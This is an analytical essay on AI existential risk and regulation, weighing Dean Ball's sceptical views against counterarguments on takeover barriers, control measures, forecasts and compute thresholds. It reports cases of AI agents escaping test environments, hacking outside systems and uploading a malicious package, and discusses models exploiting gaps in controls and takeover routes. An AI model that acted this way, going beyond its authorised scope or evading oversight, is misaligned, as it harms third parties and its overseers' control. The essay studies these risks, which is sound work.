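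If thinking alone cannot reveal how the world works, an AI has to run experiments, which take time and money. Ball concludes that a takeover would involve too many steps that need capital, too many unpredictable systems, too much knowledge that people keep secret or never write down, and too many procedures with human oversight. He doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would stop an AI, but he thinks that together they make existential risk from AI "highly unlikely".

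The argument works against the most extreme scenarios. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a global ban on advanced AI, has described a superintelligence that designs a sequence of genetic material and uses it to start building molecular machines. Ball says he would support a ban too if he thought an AI could master that technology overnight. But a takeover might not require such technology. The blogger alont, in *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, replies that people reshape complex systems every day without predicting them perfectly, so AI becomes dangerous when it handles such systems better than people do. People have driven many species to extinction, for example, without being able to forecast an ecosystem. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a capable system would choose plans that do not require impossible predictions.

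Hidden knowledge is a more serious obstacle. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, where much of the expertise is held across the organisation rather than by any single employee. As alont points out, spies have stolen closely guarded secrets before, including those of the Manhattan Project. But Ball is right that theft would not be enough, because a spy who photographs a chip design still can't run the factory. However, an AI could leave the engineers at their jobs and gain influence over whoever gives them orders.

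The need for capital looks like a weaker obstacle than it did when Ball wrote. By September 2026 he was himself describing "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An agent that can pay for its own servers is hard to switch off, even if it can't afford to build a chip factory, which costs far more.

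In a reply beneath *2023*, one reader asked Ball which jobs AI would never be able to do. The reader argued that engineers with ordinary human foresight already build the extraordinarily complicated machines that print advanced chips. If AI could do that work and every other job in the economy, it could survive without people and would no longer need godlike powers to take over. The reader agreed that a takeover is unlikely before then, because the AI would still need people to keep it running.

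This is a better test than Ball's rivers and lakes. He expects machines more intelligent than people within about a decade, but he doubts that AI will displace the vast majority of human labour. His low estimate of the risk depends heavily on that doubt, which he supports less well than his claim that superintelligence would not be all-knowing. He also wants governments to back automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments at once. If these laboratories work, they will lower one of the barriers he is counting on to keep the risk low.

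### Slow adoption and outside controls

An AI that could do every job would still need people to assign it the work. While in government, Ball saw how hard it was for the armed forces to use AI at all. He told 80,000 Hours that connecting the military's equipment to a common system might take 15 or 20 years, and that some nuclear submarines now in service will not retire until the 2050s. He thinks these obstacles make an overnight takeover implausible.

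Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can go only as fast as organisations can change, and it is slowest where mistakes can kill. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow too, and they think this provides protection. A system would have to work well in small jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, so its owners would have many chances to notice a dangerous tendency.

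They also deny that control depends on alignment alone. The owners of a misaligned model can limit its access, monitor its actions, require a person's approval for risky ones and install automatic cut-offs. Banks similarly restrict who can move money because they do not assume that all their employees are honest. On this view, a catastrophe requires both that the model is misaligned and that all the controls around it fail, so it could be much less likely than misalignment.

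That holds only if the failures are reasonably independent. If a model misbehaves in one case in ten, and its controls fail in one case in ten for unrelated reasons, both happen in one case in a hundred. But if the model misbehaves mainly when it finds a gap in the controls, both could happen in close to one case in ten.

The break-ins of 2026 tested both parts of the argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the setup connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real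 and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

OpenAI had a similar failure that summer. Axios reports that OpenAI's test agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on his OpenAI team's blog, Ball (2026) wrote that the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated or authorised.

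These incidents are good evidence of misalignment but poor evidence that a takeover is near. The Claude models were carrying out hacking exercises that people had set them, and there is no sign that they were seeking power for its own sake. Anthropic could investigate what had happened and publish the results, so it had not lost control in the sense used here. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, accepts that AI systems pose risks but rejects the popular description of them. The incidents do count against relying on slow adoption, because no bank or army had to adopt these models before they could do damage. Their developers had already given them hacking tools and, by accident, access to the internet. The outer controls failed through an ordinary mistake while the models' own judgement was bad. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that this is a reason to build better controls,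 but it is also a reason to doubt that companies already have them.

Ball seems to have taken the Hugging Face case seriously. In August he wrote that people were right to worry about what a superintelligence "untethered" from human control might mean for their institutions and their lives. He gave no new figure, and he still called concentration of power the largest long-run risk.

### Will companies make AI safe because it sells?

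Ball also argues that the market rewards alignment, in case he is wrong about the obstacles to a takeover. In Hyperdimensional he compares alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags, because people will not hand important work to a system whose judgement they don't trust. Language models seemed to him easier to align than human beings. He expects developers to keep improving their methods without ever finding a complete solution, and he rejects the idea that they have to get alignment right on the first try.

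But customers can pay only for the behaviour they see. As alont argues, a company can show that its model follows instructions and refuses to help make a bioweapon, but nobody can yet prove that a model is aligned rather than just well behaved while people are watching. Gradual improvement also requires developers to survive their mistakes, which they usually can with today's models. The argument for getting it right first time applies to a system that could prevent its own correction, and developers may not know in advance which system that will be.

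Ball told Shapira that none of the big AI companies would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government, and that they would probably call the government instead. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. Ball is probably right about the companies' intentions, but those intentions help only if a company can recognise the danger. Withholding the model may also come too late if the trouble starts during testing, as it did with the break-ins.

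In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That is hard to reconcile with Ball's judgement, earlier that year, that the technical problem was on track for the coming years. But Ball had qualified his judgement by imagining a future Claude embedded in much of America's infrastructure, and a successor whose training data showed how dependent people had become on Claude. He wrote that nobody knows how much harder alignment would be in that world.

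### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI that does AI research could shorten the time that slow adoption and gradual improvement would otherwise allow for a response. Bengio describes a developer that has trained one system to be as good as its best researchers and can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without rest. The copies would build better systems, which would do better research. This could take AI from human level to superintelligence in months, while legislatures and treaty negotiators usually need years to act.

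Ball accepts much of this. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he wrote that the leading labs had begun to automate large parts of their research and that their effective workforces would grow to hundreds of thousands. But he had earlier told 80,000 Hours that he saw three limits. He thought developers had probably made most of the easy discoveries. They would also be short of computing power for at least five years, and automated researchers would need a great deal of it. Finally, AI was still a long way from having an important idea and pursuing it for weeks or months.

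Ball's essay gives a range of possible speed-ups. It starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that improved methods let each lab get about four times as much from the same computing power every year. The last column below shows how long a gain that now takes a year would take in each scenario.

| Effect of automating research | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for one year's gain at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
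| None | 4 times | 12 months |
| Gain rises by a fifth | 4.8 times | 10.6 months |
| Gain doubles | 8 times | 8 months |
| Gain rises tenfold, in line with the number of researchers | 40 times | 4.5 months |

Ball thinks the bottom row is unlikely. He also allows that the nature of AI could change in a way its human developers could describe but did not invent, a possibility that cannot be shown in the table.

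In every row, research is assumed to speed up once and then stay at the new pace. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, worries that the pace could keep rising. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he explains that full automation would mean better methods directly increase the number and quality of the researchers looking for the next improvement. He thinks full automation could take from several months to several years.

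The two disagree about whether diminishing returns would outweigh a growing workforce of automated researchers. Suppose a lab can run twice as many of them each time efficiency doubles. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, it arrives sooner and progress accelerates. If it takes more than twice as much work, it arrives later and progress slows, even with twice as many researchers. Ball's argument holds only in the second case. A shortage of computing power for experiments would support it, because extra researchers achieve little if they have to wait for the same machines.

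In Hyperdimensional, Ball himself gave reasons why two of his limits might matter less. He wrote that AI models still rarely came up with great research ideas, but perhaps they would not need to, because one brilliant person could have many automated junior researchers test an idea. The other limit was computing power, and every leading lab was about to start using far larger data centres. That might not end the shortage, since the automated researchers would use up much of the new supply. People would still have to argue over which projects got the machines, and Ball thought those arguments were much harder to automate than coding.

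Success in mathematics is weak evidence about loss of control. In September 2025 Ball told 80,000 Hours that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, without any new kind of model. He also told Shapira that by about 2030 AI might have largely solved mathematics without posing the dangers that worried Tegmark. He can consistently expect mathematical success without those dangers because he thinks a takeover would require laboratories, capital and secrets, none of which mathematics needs.

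AI has apparently begun to speed up research at OpenAI to some degree. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company described how its models were helping its research, while Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. So far the public evidence shows AI doing a large and growing share of the work, but not the runaway acceleration that would overwhelm Ball's limits. Outsiders might learn of such an acceleration late, because this research happens inside companies.

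### What the forecasters say

The most careful attempt to assemble a panel of forecasters on existential risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions about world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments.

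The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and most of it remained after a later collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters.

Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI. That narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents evidently had no settled estimate.

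More recent figures come mostly from individuals who work on AI safety. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In a lecture quoted in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), he used a broader measure, giving "maybe 20 percent" to the possibility that within a year misalignment would prevent his listeners from living normally because they were dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimates a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

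| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2025 | AI takes control and kills large numbers | Not stated | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | Not stated | 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI causes extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
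| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| Tegmark, 2025 | People lose control of superintelligence | Not stated | Over 90% |

Tegmark's figure assumes that governments keep letting companies launch superintelligence without approval. The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging the column would be meaningless. Safety researchers are also more likely than other people to have chosen their work because they were worried about the danger, though they know the models better than most outsiders do. Even so, Ball's estimate is unusually low. It is about a fortieth of the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and they were the sceptical group in the tournament. At 0.38%, the example rule from the start of this section would be worth more than ten times its cost.

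Narayanan and Kapoor would give little weight to any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no set of similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This is a fair objection to precise estimates, but it applies as much to 0.01% as to 10%, so it cannot justify acting as though the risk were very small.

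The superforecasters' record on AI gives a more specific reason for doubt. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035. The experts' median was 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

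How much this should raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk depends on how they reached it. A forecaster might have given superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did. Together these give a risk of 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the forecaster now thinks superintelligence is 90% likely, the risk rises to 1.8%. That increase is large enough to change whether many rules seem worthwhile, but the estimate is still far below Christiano's. Faster progress might also raise the 2%, because it leaves less time to make systems safe.

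Ball would not need the first correction, since he started at 80 to 90%. His low estimate depends entirely on the second number, which he argues should be low. He told Shapira that people who list the dangers of a technology tend to imagine it hitting a society that does nothing in response. Anyone who had seen today's AI tools five years early would have predicted ruined elections and no jobs left for software engineers. This argument is reasonable for damage that builds up while people can still react. It is less reassuring about a system that could stop them from reacting, and no forecaster has a track record of predicting that.

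## Can regulation reduce the risk?

Critics who argue from tractability think that the share of the risk a rule removes (f) is close to zero, or that the danger it adds (q) is larger than the danger it removes. How right they are depends heavily on the intervention.

### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

Dean Ball's main objection is that lawmakers would be writing rules for a technology whose eventual form nobody knows. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills after release. He imagines asking a future model to operate a construction machine that never appeared in its training data. A person would recognise the brake and the steering wheel and work out the rest by trial and error, but he thought the best models of September 2025 could not do this without a lot of help. Developers might solve this by giving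 a model an enormous working memory to consult everything it has recently seen while its trained parameters stay fixed, or they might find a way for the model to update those parameters as it works.

Ball says the two futures would need quite different governance. If a model's parameters stay fixed, testers can examine the same model that people will later use. But if the parameters change with experience, a model that passed every test in January may behave differently by June, and two copies doing different jobs may no longer resemble each other. A law that relies on testing before release would then miss much of the danger. Legislators could amend it, but Ball worries about path dependence because they often pass rules and then neglect them.

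Ball worries that a law could make open-weight models impractical before anyone knows whether they are beneficial. These models, which anyone can download and run, might stop a few AI companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and Ball first entered the field to defend them for that reason. But he also told 80,000 Hours that they might turn out to be terrible. He therefore accepts small steps now but no large ones. He thinks someone who is 60 or 70% confident in a picture of the future can invest their own money based on it, but should want more confidence before imposing a policy on everyone else.

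Ball thinks governments should sometimes act before a risk arrives. For example, a large enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, and the US government has already set standards for replacements. Mathematicians could describe that problem exactly before anyone had built the machine. Ball sees biosecurity and cybersecurity as similar but vaguer problems that governments can usefully prepare for. Nobody can yet describe loss of control precisely enough to write an equivalent standard for it.

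His own record is an example of acting late. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported its narrower successor in 2025, partly because he had since concluded from OpenAI's first reasoning model that powerful abilities were arriving quickly. He points out that no catastrophe that the first bill would have prevented occurred in the meantime. That is true, but it is weak evidence, because if the yearly risk were 1%, 99 years in 100 would pass without a catastrophe whether or not the bill was worth having.

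Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, replied that a government that waits for a clear view of the danger may act too late. Passing rules a little early would let officials see how they work and improve them each year. He also doubted that the view would ever become clear, because the technology will keep changing. This is a serious problem for Ball, who expects general superintelligence within about ten years. If a law takes two years to pass and an agency takes another year to hire its staff, the process has to start at least three years before the danger arrives, when there may be nothing unusual to see.

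Ball also argues for delay on the grounds that advanced AI will transform government. He sees little point in adapting ageing institutions to regulate a technology that will soon make better ones possible. But the old institutions will still be in charge during the transition, when the danger may be greatest.

Some of the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend makes sense on either view. They think governments should be willing to spend extraordinary sums on preparation, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Ball could accept the new channels of information they want. He would find the new legal authorities harder to accept, because he doubts that a government with the power to block a model would use that power only in an emergency.

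### Do compute thresholds age too fast?

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and many proposals do this with a compute threshold. The usual American threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, performed during training. Reaching it would take just under four months with 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains.

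*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives three reasons for basing regulation on training compute. Among models of the same type, more training compute usually means more capability. Officials can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

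Little scientific evidence supports the exact numbers. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, wrote that there was "no solid evidence" for the American or European figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that no research shows that models become dangerous at 10^26. Supporters of the California bill chose that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough proxies, so their main complaint is that this one is getting worse.

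OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time to do so. Its ability therefore depends partly on inference compute, the computing power used to run it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. None of the regulatory regimes compared in *Beyond Training* attaches any duty to inference compute.

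*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the law could keep the 10^26 threshold for ordinary models and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long thinking. Many methods of using extra inference compute also stop improving results beyond some point, so a small model cannot always match a large one by using more of it.

Even when a threshold covers the first model with a dangerous ability, later models may offer the same ability far more cheaply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

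At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of a fixed ability falls tenfold in about 11 months and a hundredfold in 21 or 22. But Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score initially falls 75-fold a year, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The second row below is based on the assumption that the rate slows steadily over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold.

| Measure | Cost today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
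|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, constant 13-fold fall | $1,000 | $77 | $6 | $0.46 |
| Fixed score, fast fall that slows | $1,000 | $27 | $3 | $0.60 |
| Zhu's quality-adjusted price | $1,000 | $482 | $232 | $112 |

The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimated that posted prices across the market for models of the same quality roughly halved each year. It also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more text per task. The lowest price matters most for misuse, since a person looking for a dangerous ability can shop around. But a long job with many steps may resemble a completed task more than an exam question, so the first two rows could greatly exaggerate how quickly such jobs become cheap.

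These are all prices for using a finished model, whereas a compute threshold measures the computation used to train one. The price of an answer can fall because chips get cheaper, because a company accepts a loss to win customers, or because a small model can now do what only a large one could do before. Only the last necessarily changes how much training an ability takes. Dario Amodei's estimate that better methods get about four times as much from the same computing power each year is a better guide to how fast that amount falls. On that estimate, an ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in a year, and soon afterwards a developer could reach it without crossing the American threshold. The computation required would fall below the European threshold in less than three years.

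Thresholds can also cover too many companies. As chips improve, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including many that are far from the frontier. David Sacks made this complaint about the lower threshold in Anthropic's draft bill. Officials could raise the number, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can do so without a new law. The Center wants Congress to ask federal experts for a definition based on dangerous abilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that is premature, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

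One proposal is to regulate the developer instead of each model. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power, which in 2025 would have meant five to ten American firms. Nobody would have to decide whether a failed training run counts towards the total computing power used for a model. The rules could also cover the company's own practices, such as whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A revenue threshold would be simpler, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

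If the danger of loss of control comes first from the most capable systems, a developer-based law works best against it, because the law covers whoever builds those systems. It is less effective against an ability that is dangerous no matter who has it, since a small company might reproduce that ability cheaply a year or two later.

Outdated thresholds also matter less when the rules are light. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that if a threshold only decides who must register a model, a badly drawn one means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They think thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The objection that thresholds become outdated is much stronger against a licensing law, where a badly drawn threshold could keep a harmless product off the market or let a dangerous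 one through.

### Open weights and foreign developers

Even a well-drafted American law applies only where American officials can enforce it, and Sacks estimated in June 2026 that Chinese developers were six to nine months behind. Open-weight models also offer a way around national rules, because their developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The two problems overlap because China's AI industry relies heavily on open weights (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

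The leakage argument is strongest against a slowdown. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could use up between a fifth and a half of the lead that Sacks described. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model. But the wait would recur with every new model, and China would not have to observe it. A transparency law delays almost nothing, so it gives foreign competitors little chance to catch up.

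Leakage would also have to be very large to cancel the whole benefit of a rule. If American companies account for 80% of the risk and a rule halves that risk, the total falls by 40%. The risk from everyone else would have to triple to make up the difference. That could happen if the rule let a careless developer take the lead, but it seems unlikely if foreign companies carried on as before.

The order in which developers reach an ability also affects the risk of losing control of AI. If the most capable systems are the first dangerous ones, a rule that makes the leading developers more careful protects people during the months before others catch up. Governments could use that time to repair vulnerable software, and researchers could study the new systems before they spread widely. The rule would add little lasting safety unless they used the time well.

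The United States has some influence over foreign developers through the supply of chips. Stewart cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in that supply. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Export controls can therefore slow foreign developers, but some chips still get through.

China already has rules for AI, although opponents of regulation often describe it as a country that would race ahead without them. Casper and colleagues compared governments on 15 measures for producing evidence about AI, such as model registration and incident reporting. In February 2025, China had three fully in place and six in part. The United States had one, a government institute for AI safety, though three states have since passed transparency laws.

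China's enacted rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and public generative AI services show that its government is willing to restrict AI developers. But none of those rules is aimed at a model that resists correction, so they aren't evidence that China would match an American rule on loss of control. Whether it would depends on how its leaders see the danger, and that could change with the evidence.

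### Who would end up controlling the regulator?

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry bends its regulator to its own purposes. Ball worries more that groups outside the AI industry will do this to an AI regulator. He told 80,000 Hours that once AI threatens the jobs of teachers, actors and therapists, their organisations will use every power the government has, and that an agency set up to prevent catastrophes would be convenient for them. It might end up deciding how many human teachers a classroom needs. He cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services, which he regards as interest-group politics.

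Those laws are evidence that professions will try to protect themselves, but they also weaken Ball's argument. Both states passed them without a frontier AI agency for interest groups to capture. If these groups can get what they want from a legislature, a safety agency adds less to their power than he suggests. They would have more reason to capture an agency that had to approve every new model than one that collected incident reports.

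In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepts that AI companies put the world at risk but expects governments to make matters worse. He argues that politicians have little reason to care about a catastrophe because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders or after the next election. They have much stronger reasons to want military AI. He points to nuclear technology, where governments regulated civilian power strictly while racing one another to build weapons.

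Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed at the height of the American environmental movement. It makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Campaigners got the law they wanted, but Tabarrok argues that it now obstructs the fight against climate change. By his account, established industries won exemptions for oil and gas and for highways, while newer and cleaner projects such as solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail had to wait for the paperwork. He thinks AI safety campaigners should expect no better a result, especially since many of them want a similar permit system for models.

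Tabarrok's example is a good warning about permits but a poor guide to regulation in general. The same movement also won the Clean Air Act, and governments later removed lead from petrol and banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those rules targeted pollutants that scientists could measure. Scientists can't yet measure misalignment in the same way, so a law against it may well resemble environmental review more than a ban on leaded petrol. But to support his argument, Tabarrok would have to show that such failures are the normal result, which he cannot do with one law.

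A commenter on Tabarrok's essay asked why anyone should trust companies instead, if they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms take the long term into account better than politicians do, because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire still looks after the soil, since ruined land would sell for less. The farmer bears that loss because he owns the land, but an AI company's shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however many other people its model harms. The share price therefore leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe.

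Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about AI, answered in the same discussion that supporters of regulation know how often it misfires but think the alternative is worse. He also feared regulatory capture, and thought that a system of tests and safety measures might slow everyone except the large companies that most needed to slow down. At a minimum, he proposed that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and explain why they believe those systems are safe. This would be harder to capture than licensing, because a company gains little from weakening a rule that only requires it to publish information.

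Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed with Ball about severe measures. He thought the regulation that the most pessimistic people want had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarian government or because officials would be worse at aligning AI than companies are. He had also seen little serious writing about how capture might increase the danger. In the formula's terms, he was saying that supporters had neglected q despite working hard on f.

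A regulator can also fail because it does not understand the technology it regulates. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems. He considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, so he fairly clearly holds the position this report examines. But he does not want companies to assess their own systems, and would support giving independent testers real access to companies' internal models.

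The Cato Institute takes a similar position in one commentary, describing loss-of-control risks, among others, as "very much real" and existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate them. Its other scholars have not conceded this as clearly. In the same commentary, Cato argues that complexity is no excuse for inaction and offers as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that polices American stockbrokers under a legal framework set by Congress. According to Lawfare, officials in the executive branch are considering a similar body for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and a company could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

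Ball has worked with Fathom, a nonprofit, on a related idea in which several private bodies would supervise AI companies. The government would license these bodies and occasionally check their work. He borrows from banking, where a supervisor can tell a bank that something is legal but could escalate, then check six months later what the bank has done about it. He said he was about 65 to 70% happy with the general approach.

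Private supervisors could hire faster and pay better than a government agency, but they bring back the risk of capture by the companies they supervise. Lorica notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments. If AI companies could choose among competing supervisors, the most lenient one would win customers. A public body could prevent this by assigning supervisors to companies and collecting the fees itself. That would require some state capacity, though much less than testing the models would.

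### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

Amodei's waiting period and the bans on recursive self-improvement would both be difficult to write into law, because lawmakers would have to define what they cover. Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes a single improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. He asks whether a ban would apply to a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

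A broad definition would cover work that companies already do routinely. Ball told 80,000 Hours that developers had been using each model to help make the next one since at least GPT-4. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped improve training and support the release of later versions. A narrow definition, such as research with no human involvement, would be easy to avoid, because a company could keep one employee to approve experiments that AI had designed, run and interpreted.

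Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a successor that falls below the threshold. Perhaps the law should cover the successor because a regulated model helped to invent it. But human researchers may have contributed too, and the successor may discover another design. Officials would have to decide how much of each design came from the model rather than the researchers, and how many generations of successors the law should cover.

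A legislature could avoid some of this by regulating a decision instead of a process. Lorica thinks requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before they use it to develop its successor would be more practical, at least in principle. He also accepts short delays to finish safety tests. He is less convinced by proposals for three to nine months of public use first, because ordinary customers' use would not reveal what the model might do with access to a company's research tools. Someone would still have to decide what counts as passing the evaluation.

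Disclosure depends least on the definition of self-improvement, because a company could report the share of its research computing that AI agents direct, or how much faster its projects now run, without settling that definition. Companies might measure these things differently at first, but officials could still see whether the numbers were rising quickly. A ban needs a definition that courts can enforce, and nobody has yet proposed a convincing one.

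### How much evidence should a law need?

People who make the tractability arguments often ask for better evidence before governments act. Bommasani and colleagues asked for this in September 2024, when California was deciding whether to pass its first frontier safety bill. They wrote that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance which discoveries should lead to which policies.

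Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is biased towards complacency, partly because companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. In earlier disputes, including the one over tobacco, companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

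They also noted that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to AI companies that the statement did not list. A general note about unlisted affiliations appeared the following month. Readers should have known about these interests from the start, but the interests don't make the argument wrong, and no such ties were reported for most of the signatories.

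The more useful part of the reply distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process rules govern how developers do it, as nutrition labelling requirements do for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce that evidence.

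They call the downside of such rules practically negligible, which is too strong. The environmental review law in Tabarrok's example is a process rule, since it requires agencies to write studies but does not forbid them to build anything. It became expensive because projects had to wait for the studies and opponents could challenge their thoroughness in court. Paperwork for AI would stay cheap only if releases did not depend on anyone approving it.

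The two sides were closer than their dispute suggested. The 2024 statement had also called for more transparency and said a registry of capable models might help. In July 2025 many of the same people, with several new co-authors, published a paper in *Science* that moved closer to their critics. It favoured more openness from companies, outside testing before release and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani said policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to block regulation in the past.

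The remaining dispute is whether light rules, such as disclosure laws, will lead to heavier ones, as critics fear. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the disclosed information persuaded policymakers, which is how democratic government should work. Ball's account of interest groups suggests that an agency could also grow because it is useful to people with unrelated aims. Both can happen, but a law can make the second less likely by giving the agency that receives the reports no power over AI releases.

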